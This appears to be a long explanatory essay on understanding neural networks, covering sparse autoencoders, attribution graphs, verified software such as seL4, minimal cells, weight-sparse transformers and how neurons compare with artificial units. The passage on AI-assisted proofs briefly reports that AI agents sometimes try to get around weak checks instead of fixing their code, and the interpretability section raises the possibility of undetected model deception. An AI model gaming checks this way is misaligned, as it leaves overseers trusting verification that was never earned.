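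It therefore took several groups more than three years to explain a network that can only answer 12,769 questions. They also had an advantage that researchers lack with most networks, because mathematicians already knew how to turn addition into rotation. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that researchers have found similar features in large language models doing arithmetic, so some of what the groups learned may apply to those models. But for most of what a language model does, researchers have no textbook method to look for.

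### Sparse autoencoders

In the addition network, most units had one frequency each. Units in language models are harder to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Superposition is a likely cause, but units can be mixed without it. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-or-off unit and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different word. If the unit comes on for only one kind, the model predicts that word perfectly but can only give equal probability to the other three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the unit comes on for two kinds, the model always splits its prediction equally between two words, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours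 the mixed unit even without superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the features. It takes the activity x of a layer and approximates it as a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present, which cannot be negative. There are more features than units. Training penalises the autoencoder for errors in reconstructing x and for the total of the f's, so it learns to describe each input with few features.

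The penalty is necessary because many sums give the same x. In the earlier example of superposition, three features share two units, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The activity (0.5, 0.87) could mean A + B or 2A + 2B + C, since equal amounts of all three features cancel out. The penalty selects A + B because its f's add up to 2, while those of the other sum add up to 5. That is the right answer if features are usually absent, which is also when superposition is useful.

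Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on eight billion samples of activity from a layer with 512 units. They focused on a version with 4,096 features and concluded that the typical feature was interpretable. They chose a fairly weak method because a stronger one might find features in the activity that the language model itself could not use. But they found no satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working, and they took no position on whether models are made of features or features are just a convenient description.

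In 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and the model steered conversations back to the bridge whatever people asked. This popular demonstration is good evidence that the feature influences what the model says, but it doesn't show that other features correspond as clearly to a single concept or that the list of identified features is complete.

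### Descent from models of the visual cortex

The idea behind sparse autoencoders came from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained the network described earlier, whose units came to respond to edges, like cells in V1. The network rebuilt small patches of ten landscape photographs from 192 patterns, with a penalty for using many at once. An older method, principal component analysis, had produced patterns that spread across the whole patch, and most of them resembled nothing known in the cortex.

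*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) studied codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, as occurs in superposition. The main technical difference from a sparse autoencoder is speed. The 1997 system settled gradually on the best combination of elements for each picture, while a sparse autoencoder produces its answer in one pass and so can handle billions of samples.

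Olshausen and Field were proposing how the brain might encode pictures, whereas interpretability researchers use the same mathematics to read a code that an artificial network has already learned. Olshausen and Field also tested their method on artificial pictures made from known components, and it recovered those components. Interpretability researchers cannot make the same check on a language model because nobody has a list of its true features.

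### Tracing one answer

Explaining a computation requires knowing both its features and how they affect one another. In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that contributed to a particular answer and the influences between them. *Circuit Tracing* explains how to build one using a trained "replacement model", in which components called transcoders replace the layers of ordinary units. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so its features represent steps in the computation.

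One graph concerned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic had released the previous year. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features related to Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". It had evidently worked out the state as an intermediate step rather than simply memorising a link between Dallas and Austin.

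Checking the original model is important because a replacement model could reach the same answer by a different route, as the digital and mechanical clocks do. The graphs also do not explain why the model attended to some earlier words and not others, and Anthropic's researchers reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph usually captures only part of the mechanism behind one answer to one prompt, whereas the explanation of the addition network covers every question that network can answer.

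### Trouble with the features

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists several known faults of sparse autoencoders. Some features never activate, and others are near duplicates. Another fault, "absorption", results from the penalty on the total strength of active features. Suppose a model represents a tiger as "animal" plus "tiger", with a strength of 1 in each of two perpendicular directions. Using both features gives a total strength of 2. A single feature that points between them reconstructs the same activity at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the autoencoder lowers the penalty by folding "animal" into "tiger". It may then have a feature that seems to mean "animal" but does not activate for tigers.

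Features can also depend on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the language model Llama 3, using the same data but different random starting weights, and reported in 2025 that only about 30% of the features matched. One would expect more agreement if the autoencoders were simply finding features already in the model. Their reconstructions of a model's activity also lose information. In 2024 OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When OpenAI fed the reconstructed activity back into GPT-4, it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

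In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more practical failure. It had tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training examples. The team compared them with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect. Detectors that used a few autoencoder features did worse on the unfamiliar requests, and retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team gave further research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

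The comparison was fair for that purpose, but it favours probes in one respect. A probe needs someone to decide in advance what to look for and label examples of it. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it may still help researchers discover things nobody thought to look for.

### Pragmatic and ambitious goals

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse engineer networks completely. It would instead choose specific safety problems, try simple methods first, and judge its progress on measurable tasks. Barez and colleagues count this "pragmatic" approach and the "ambitious" pursuit of complete understanding among six current orientations in the field.

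The case for pragmatism is that a feature can look meaningful and still be useless. Testing features on a task with a measurable result, such as catching harmful requests, quickly shows whether they are useful. Researchers spent years on autoencoders before comparing them on such a task with a probe that needs much less compute.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that complete understanding was still worth pursuing. One argument is that measurable tasks cover only the failures people can already test for. A probe that detects today's harmful requests might miss a future model's deception, and nobody could say when the probe would stop working without understanding the mechanism. Yip and colleagues had made a related point about the addition network. If any part of a network is unexplained, the network may behave unexpectedly, so a partial explanation cannot support guarantees about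 the worst case.

The evidence so far favours the pragmatists on the speed of progress and the ambitious side on what would count as success. Nobody has explained a large model completely, and progress on modular addition has been discouragingly slow. But a good score on a safety task does not explain the model, and a team that pursues only such scores may never learn whether an explanation was possible. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it was still unclear whether current mechanistic methods were suitable for the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

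In 2026, Anthropic's Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns of activity in a language model for concepts such as joy, anger, calm and loneliness, and could change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. The patterns reflected the emotion relevant at that point in a conversation. The researchers found no lasting activity that amounted to a mood, and stressed that their results do not imply that the model feels anything.

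The larger gap is in theory. In an August 2026 talk, Josh Batson of Anthropic compared untrained networks to physical systems and trained ones to biological systems, which are full of accidents and traces of the world they developed in. According to the abstract of Batson (2026), in *Interpretability*, researchers have linked some behaviour to particular directions and matrices in a model, but lack a strong theory of why the model's data, design and training produce them.

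### Olah's appeal to neuroscientists

In 2026 Olah spoke by video to Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference that drew 1,366 people to Lisbon. He asked for the talk not to go online, so the best account is an attendee's, in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays* (2026). Olah urged the audience to help understand language models and said they had two to three years to influence how AI turned out.

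The attendee recalls him giving two main reasons. Language models have neurons of a sort, so neuroscientists' skills should apply. The models are also easier to study than brains, so if people can't understand them, people probably can't understand the brain either. He replied to critics who call progress in AI "just engineering, not science" that evolution, which produced the brain, was also endless tinkering.

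The talk was poorly received. The audience applauded a hostile question, and memes appeared in the conference chat. The attendee thought Olah was right on the technical points but had misjudged his listeners. Many scientists who wanted to study intelligence in general had already left for AI, and those who stayed tended to care about animals and brains for their own sake.

His second argument is also weaker than it sounds. Full access makes experiments on a language model easier, but the model may hold more knowledge than most animals' brains, and researchers understand a fly's motion-detecting circuit better than they understand most behaviour of language models. Failure to understand language models would be a reason to doubt that we can understand a human brain, but not necessarily a fly's.

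### What the fields have borrowed

Olshausen and Field's sparse coding is probably neuroscience's most important contribution to interpretability. Neuroscientists have in turn adapted interpretability's method of optimising stimuli. They fit a network to a neuron's responses, create a picture that strongly excites the network, and show it to the animal. Olah doubted that this establishes causes in the brain as firmly as optimising stimuli does in an artificial network, because some of what appears in the picture may affect only the fitted network.

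The fields have also partly exchanged aims. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes neuroscience as moving towards prediction, with large networks trained on brain recordings and public rankings of models, while machine learning has taken up the search for mechanisms. The exchange is far from complete. *Towards a unified interpretability of artificial and biological networks*, an online essay, observes that both fields moved from studying single neurons to studying features, but that many methods in each field remain unknown in the other.

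In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes using artificial networks to test the common set of tools that neuroscientists rely on to analyse recordings. There is little evidence that these tools quickly find what matters. Jonas and Kording had run a similar test on a microprocessor, and critics objected that a designed chip is too unlike a brain. That objection applies less to a trained network, since nobody chose its weights and it often spreads one function over many units.

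A fair test needs a network whose workings people already know, which rules out nearly all networks. The addition networks are an exception, and Zhong and colleagues in effect ran such a test on them. They applied principal component analysis, which neuroscientists often use to summarise the activity of many cells, to each network's representation of numbers. The analysis correctly revealed the circles in both the Clock and the Pizza networks, so it could not show which method a network was using.

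To find out which method each network used, the researchers measured how a tiny change to each input would affect the score of an answer. The Pizza method uses only the midpoint between the two inputs, so moving either one should have the same effect. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, one network scored 99% and the other 33%. When the researchers isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the first network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Both measurements require the network's exact internal numbers, and no method of recording from a brain provides the equivalent.

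## Systems built to be understood

Nobody chose the weights of the addition networks, so researchers had to work out afterwards what those weights did. Some people try to avoid this problem by building systems that are easy to follow from the start. This usually takes more work or makes the system perform worse, and it does not always give them the understanding they wanted.

### A kernel with a proof

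An operating system's kernel controls the computer's memory and processor for every other program, so a single mistake in it can expose the whole machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and a common rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) describes the first kernel whose code was mathematically proved to meet its specification.

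The developers of seL4 made the proof feasible by keeping file systems, networking and device drivers out of the kernel, which left about 8,500 lines of C code to verify. Those components run as separate programs, which the kernel keeps apart from one another.

The central proof shows that seL4's C code always matches its specification, a more abstract description of what each operation should do. Anyone who wants to know how seL4 will behave can therefore read the specification instead of the code. The proof also rules out many common faults, such as crashes and writing past the end of an array.

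People wrote most of the proof by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked each step. This took 11 person-years, not counting tools that other projects could reuse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the figure at about 20 person-years in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, which probably includes the tools. The first version of the proof had 200,000 lines, about 24 for each line of C, and the proofs have since grown to well over a million.

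Heiser reports that the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. If that held indefinitely, a specification 1,000 times as long would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years. Splitting it into 1,000 equal modules that people could verify separately would ideally reduce this to 11,000 person-years. But seL4's few functions depend so closely on one another that it hardly divides into modules, so its developers had to keep it small.

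This simplicity also made the kernel hard to use. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes", and most of the successful products built on it needed either help from its creators or several graduates of his university. The kernel now runs in mass-produced electric cars. At a hacking conference in 2021, nobody managed to compromise a drone that used it.

### What the proof assumes

The seL4 proof assumes that a small amount of assembly code is correct, that the kernel starts up properly, and that the hardware works as its makers describe. It applies only to systems that use one processor core, and it does not rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns a secret from how long another takes. Users do not have to trust the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, because a separate tool proves that the translation has the same meaning.

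Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, is still extending them. In June it finished verifying a version of seL4 for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, though so far only on one family of processors. In August it completed a proof that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors stops programs from learning information without permission.

A specification can also be wrong. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. The seL4 team reduced this risk by proving that their specification enforces certain security properties. However, nobody can prove that a specification includes everything people expect, because those expectations are informal.

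Components that are each correct can still work badly together, as Anjana Rajan said in a keynote at the seL4 Summit (2026). For example, a heater and a window controller might each follow its specification, while the heater warms the room and the controller keeps opening the window to cool it.

### Cheaper proofs

AI has greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs. In an earlier study, GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 theorems selected from the seL4 project. Zhang and colleagues trained a model small enough to run on local computers, and it proved 52% of 660. The two sets of theorems differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. People had already stated each theorem and supplied the definitions and smaller results that the model needed, which is a large part of the work.

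Stronger models have since taken on whole projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports using Claude to produce a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the paper's author several months by hand.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs average nearly 1.5 million lines per library, based on the total in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security specifications* (2026) reported that in November, Google DeepMind's agents proved that the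 core encryption code of Signal, a messaging app, has the security properties the team had specified.

These were existing libraries, whereas seL4's developers had kept their kernel small so that they could verify it. The results therefore weaken the argument that people must restrict how they build something to prove it safe. But Claude proved particular security properties of the libraries, which is weaker than proving that a program does everything its specification says.

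Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and what to assume. They work for a company that sells verification, but the sorting example suggests they are right. AI agents also sometimes try to get around weak checks instead of fixing their code. Easier proofs also widen the gap between assurance and understanding. The people who verified seL4 by hand had to know why each part of it worked, but a person can now have a proof about code that nobody has read.

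### A cell with as few genes as possible

Biologists have tried to make a living thing simple enough to understand completely. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute made a synthetic copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats. The researchers wrote a version of a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman into its DNA: "What I cannot build, I cannot understand." They then set out to remove every gene the cell could do without.

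To find those genes, they inserted pieces of DNA at random places in the genome and recorded which disruptions stopped or slowed growth. They could not delete all the other genes, because two genes may do the same job, and a cell can then survive losing either one but not both.

In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute assembled a reduced genome from synthesised DNA and put it into a cell of a related species, where it replaced the cell's own genome. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes, compared with 901 in the synthetic genome they started from. It needs a rich supply of nutrients and takes about three hours to divide, compared with one hour for the natural bacterium.

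According to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, the researchers who built the simplest known cell that can grow on its own in a nutrient broth could not give a specific function for 149 of its genes, nearly a third. They could not assign 79 of those even to a broad category.

Biologists have since explained many of these genes. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, suggested looking for functions as an engineer would, by working out what jobs a cell needs done and then which genes might do them. Some of these jobs are easy to overlook. *Metabolite Damage and Damage Control in a Minimal Genome* found that the cell needs ways to repair or prevent damage to its own small molecules.

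*Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0* (2026), by Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, gives the most recent count. They compared the sequences and predicted shapes of 56 proteins that still had no informative description after Danchin and Fang's work with those of known proteins, and found likely relatives for 16. That leaves about 40 unexplained, or roughly 8% of the genes. This figure is not directly comparable with 149, which included genes whose general type of reaction biologists already knew. The 16 matches are predictions that experiments have yet to confirm.

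Some of the matches are puzzling. Many bacteria have pairs of genes in which one makes a toxin and the other makes an antitoxin that blocks it. Deleting the antitoxin gene can kill the cell because nothing then blocks the toxin. One gene in JCVI-syn3.0 resembles an antitoxin gene, but the genome no longer contains the matching toxin gene. The antitoxin should therefore be unnecessary, yet disrupting its gene still slows the cell's growth. Mushegian and colleagues suspect that the protein has a second job, much as Jacob's tinkerer might use one scrap in several ways.

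The minimal cell is a clear counterexample to Feynman's remark if the remark means that building something brings understanding of it. Its makers included genes because the cell grew badly without them, and those genes had evolved by natural selection, so they could build a working cell without knowing what every gene did. The work still helped, because biologists now have a short list of genes to explain.

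### Programs compiled into weights

People can explain every weight in a neural network if they start with the explanation and build the network from it. *Tracr* (2023), by David Lindner, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a tool for doing this. A programmer writes a short program in RASP, a language whose basic operations match things a transformer can do. Tracr then compiles the program into weights that make a transformer carry it out, without any training.

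One such program reports what fraction of the letters so far are x's. It marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to each position:

| Letter | a | x | x | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average so far | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Marking a letter depends only on that letter, so ordinary units can do it. Averaging requires information from other positions, which a transformer gets through attention. Tracr gives equal attention weight to every position up to the current one.

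Networks compiled with Tracr are useful for testing interpretability methods, because researchers know in advance how each network works. But they are much tidier than trained networks, so a method that works on them may fail on a trained one. They are also less useful for building AI, because Tracr can compile only what someone already knows how to program, which rules out anything like a language model.

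### Models that have to use named concepts

Another approach still trains the network but forces part of it to use human terms. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh, Thao Nguyen and colleagues split a network into two stages. The first estimates a list of named concepts from a picture, and the second predicts the answer from those estimates alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and the answer is the severity of arthritis.

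A doctor can check and correct the first stage's estimates. Suppose the second stage adds 2 points for bone spurs and 1 for a narrowed joint. If the first stage finds only the narrowing, the severity is 1. A doctor who sees a spur that the network missed can correct the estimate for spurs, which raises the severity to 3.

Koh and colleagues found that such models did about as well as ordinary networks at grading knee X-rays and slightly worse at identifying bird species. The larger drawback is that someone has to choose the concepts and label thousands of examples with them. If the list leaves out something important, the second stage has no legitimate way to use it.

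The network's estimates may give the second stage information that their labels don't describe. Suppose two species of bird both have striped wings, so the estimate for "striped wings" should be 1 for each. If the network learns to give 0.98 for one species and 0.93 for the other, the second stage can use the difference to tell them apart, even though the difference has nothing to do with stripes. Researchers call this leakage, and it is an example of Wentworth's point that a label does not establish what a part of a model represents. Rounding each estimate to 0 or 1 would prevent this leak, but it would also discard the network's uncertainty and could reduce accuracy.

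### Transformers with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make networks readable without choosing concepts for them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, because a unit with only a few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations. Clune and colleagues had used a similar idea when they evolved networks with a penalty on connections.

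After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in every table of weights, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. For example, if a unit had the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and could keep two, it would keep 0.9 and −0.7. They kept all the weights at first and gradually kept fewer. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. To find the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average activity. When they instead removed only the circuit, performance fell sharply. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

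One task was to close a piece of quoted text. Python lets programmers use single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The model does this with two units and one attention head:

| Text | "Quote detector" unit | "Quote type" unit |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quotation mark | Positive | Positive |
| Opening single quotation mark | Positive | Negative |

At the end of the text, the attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal from there. The model then produces a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative. The complete circuit has nine connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they also play some part in other tasks.

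Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. A high average means one list is inside another, so the text needs two closing brackets. The method is almost the same as in the Tracr example, but here the model learned it through training.

Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, which is high enough. In 40 pieces of text they give only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close just one. When the researchers tried longer lists, the model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism, because they used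 their understanding to predict a failure they had not yet seen.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They wrote that such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also chose the three circuits they studied because these looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day.

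Sparse models might still help to explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activity into that of an ordinary model. They gave both models text that began with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's activity to represent a single quotation mark instead, and used the bridges to carry that change over to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in the only other task they reported.

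*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. This is encouraging, but explaining weights one at a time may not explain what they do together. Knowing exactly what every transistor in their chip did was not enough for Jonas and Kording to understand how the processor worked.

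### Choosing what training teaches

The company Goodfire wants to make training more deliberate. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of training a model on mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training would make the model better at mathematics and also more likely to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses sparse autoencoder features to estimate what the model would learn from each training example, so that developers can keep the mathematics and reject the pirate style.

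Blocking the direction that represents pirate speech does not work, because the model learns another way to represent it during training. Goodfire says it has methods that avoid this problem, but that they mostly handle fairly simple behaviours so far. The plan depends on tools that can identify what a model is learning, so the faults of sparse autoencoders would affect it too. The plan would also let developers control some of what a model learns without having to understand the rest.

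### Understanding code that AI wrote

When a programmer describes a task and an AI model writes the code, nobody has chosen the individual lines, even though the result is ordinary software.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on the effect of this. The participants were 52 programmers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had to write two small programs with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. They all then took a quiz, without AI, on how the library worked and on reading and debugging code that used it.

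The programmers who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to check an AI model's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of them had spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant.

Participants who left most of the coding or debugging to the assistant typically scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas or asked follow-up questions about the code it had written typically scored 65% or more. However, the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scores may partly reflect differences between the participants themselves. The experiment measured what people learned about a new library in one short session, so an experienced engineer who gives a familiar task to an AI model may lose much less understanding.

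Even before AI, programmers did not always understand their software. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Was software just always too complex for humans?*, points out that decades of human-written code are turning out to be full of bugs. Large programs have many authors, some of whom leave, and nobody remembers the reason for every line. But an engineer could often ask the person who wrote a puzzling function what it was for. If an AI model wrote the function and the person using the model never studied the code, there may be nobody to ask.

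## Artificial units and learning rules beside biological ones

Artificial units are deliberately simple. Each one adds up weighted inputs and applies a fixed function, whereas a neuron in the cortex receives thousands of signals at different times and places on its dendrites. Artificial networks also learn by backpropagation, which nobody has found in a brain. These differences weaken the comparison between networks and brains only if they change what a system can compute or learn.

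### Imitating one neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried to reproduce the behaviour of one neuron with an artificial network. Nobody can record every signal that enters a living neuron, so they used a detailed simulation of a rat's pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. They sent the simulated cell random spikes through more than a thousand synapses, then trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage in the cell body and whether the cell would fire.

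As a check, the researchers also imitated a much simpler simulated neuron, which only added up its inputs, let the total leak away and fired at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit was enough to reproduce it, while the pyramidal cell took seven layers. In the version of the study published in 2021, they put the requirement for the pyramidal cell at five to eight layers, which in most cases meant about 1,000 units, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021).

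The seven-layer network explained about 95% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Simple accuracy would be a misleading measure of how well it predicted spikes, because a neuron that fires twice a second is silent in 99.8% of milliseconds, and a network that never predicted a spike would nearly always be right. The researchers instead used a measure equivalent to picking one millisecond with a spike and one without, and checking whether the network gave the first a higher chance of a spike. It did so 99.1% of the time.

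Most of the complexity came from one type of receptor, called NMDA. A synapse with NMDA receptors passes more current if the dendrite around it is already excited, so its effect depends on the activity of neighbouring synapses. The effect lasts for tens of milliseconds. In an artificial unit, each input adds the same amount to the total regardless of the other inputs. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units imitated it just as well.

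Timothy Lillicrap suggested to Quanta Magazine that if a neuron is like a five-layer network, a 50-layer image network might correspond to a chain of only ten neurons. That would weaken Gur's objection that image networks have far more layers than the visual cortex has areas. But training can change every layer of an image network, whereas in the five-layer model of a neuron, only the input weights correspond to synapses that can change with learning. The inner layers represent the cell's fixed physics.

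### A much smaller imitation

Beniaguev and colleagues warned that their figure was an upper limit, because a smaller network might exist. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues reported one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). The original network had about 10 million adjustable numbers. Theirs matched its accuracy on the same simulated cell with about 53,000, and with about 8,000 when they first grouped neighbouring synapses into branches.

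The simple neuron from the original study shows how a model can need so many fewer parameters. The neuron had 100 synapses, and the network that imitated it took as input the last 80 milliseconds of activity at each one, which required 8,000 weights. But the effect of each spike only faded at a steady rate over that time, so a model with this fading built in needs just 100 synaptic strengths and one rate of fading.

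Spieler and colleagues found that a model of the pyramidal cell needed about 20 fading memories and a small network to combine the inputs. Predictions became much worse when they simplified that network. So a cortical neuron does more than a single artificial unit, but most of the 10 million numbers came from a poor choice of network rather than the complexity of the cell.

Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat neurons. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, report that networks of every depth predicted a simulated human neuron less accurately than a simulated rat neuron. However, these studies all compare one model with another, and a living neuron might do things that the simulations leave out.

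### Exclusive-or in a dendrite

The idea that one neuron resembles a small network predates these studies. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that predicting a pyramidal neuron's firing rate takes a network with at least two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body.

In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded from pieces of cortex that surgeons had removed from people with epilepsy, and discovered an unusual electrical spike in the dendrites. Ordinary spikes are all-or-none, but this one was largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger it, and became smaller as the input grew stronger.

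A dendrite with such spikes can compute exclusive-or, the earlier problem of responding only when exactly one of two signals is on, which a single threshold unit cannot solve. If each signal alone is just strong enough to trigger the spike, either one produces a large response, but the two together exceed that strength and produce a weak one.

The recordings established that the spikes exist. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in Human Layer 2/3 Neurons*, an account by one of the laboratories, dendrites.gr, explains that the exclusive-or came from a computer model of the neuron. Nobody has shown a person's brain using it. An artificial unit can also compute exclusive-or if its function f rises and then falls. For example, f(a + b) does so when f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 0. The discovery is a good reason to doubt that a rectifier describes every part of a neuron, but a small change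 to the artificial unit would accommodate it.

### Timing, cell types and chemical signals

Neurons can respond to the order of their inputs, but a standard artificial unit cannot, because it receives them all at once. Beniaguev and colleagues simulated a single branch of a dendrite with nine synapses and found that the effect of the same nine inputs depended on their order. A network with four hidden units imitated the branch, and one of those units responded to inputs that arrived in sequence from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. Artificial networks can also detect order, but only if they receive past inputs or have memory, as recurrent networks do.

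Neurons also usually specialise in either excitation or inhibition, whereas an artificial unit can have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others. A brain can get the same result with an extra cell and a short delay. If neuron A has to excite B and inhibit C, it can excite B directly and excite an inhibitory neuron that connects to C.

The restriction matters more during learning because gradient descent can move a weight from 0.1 to −0.1, while an excitatory synapse cannot turn into an inhibitory one. Even so, *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) reports that multilayer networks can learn with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells and with error signals that the excitatory cells compute in their dendrites.

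Most artificial networks use one kind of unit, while even the motion-detecting part of a fly's brain has 64 types of neuron. Brains also use neuromodulators, which can change what a circuit does without changing its wiring. An artificial network can roughly imitate this with a signal that multiplies many weights at once, but neuromodulators can also spread beyond a synapse, act for seconds or minutes, and affect learning as well as activity.

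### Which details matter

Byrnes argues that much of this complexity may have no bearing on what the brain achieves. He draws a comparison with a transistor. Physicists describe a real transistor with a 22-parameter model, but its useful function in a computer is just to be on or off. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an online essay from June 2026, repeats the comparison.

A simulation can sometimes reproduce a system's behaviour without modelling its parts in full physical detail. One that treated the 6502 processor's transistors as simple switches could still run the original games. The same approach can fail for Thompson's evolved circuit, because its behaviour apparently depended on physical effects that a simulation left out. The processor's designers had made sure that nothing important depended on the finer physics of a transistor, but there was no evolutionary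 pressure to make the brain similarly independent of the finer physics of its neurons.

Researchers could test whether the detail of biological neurons matters to what a brain circuit does by simulating one with detailed neurons, replacing them with simple units, and retuning the connections. If the simpler circuit performed and learned equally well, a functional account of it could leave out the detail. If twenty simple units could always replace one neuron, the detail would affect how many units a network needed but not what it could do.

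Beniaguev and colleagues measured how hard it is to copy everything a neuron does in response to random input, whether or not any of it is useful, so their study was not a test of this kind. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also points out that the study did not make the reverse comparison by measuring how many biological neurons it takes to imitate an artificial network. That number might be large as well.

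In living animals, researchers could block one mechanism, such as the NMDA receptors on a particular branch, and see whether behaviour changes. Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly already offers some indirect evidence. All its neurons had the same electrical properties, yet it predicted feeding and grooming well, which suggests that simple reflexes depend little on differences between neurons. But it was wrong about a neuron that seems to use neuropeptides, which suggests that at least one of the missing details mattered.

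### Why backpropagation looks unlikely in a brain

The case against backpropagation as a theory of the brain begins with its arithmetic. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two output units through weights of 2 and −1, and the slopes of the loss at those outputs are −0.3 and 0.1. The slope for the hidden unit is

2 × (−0.3) + (−1) × 0.1 = −0.7.

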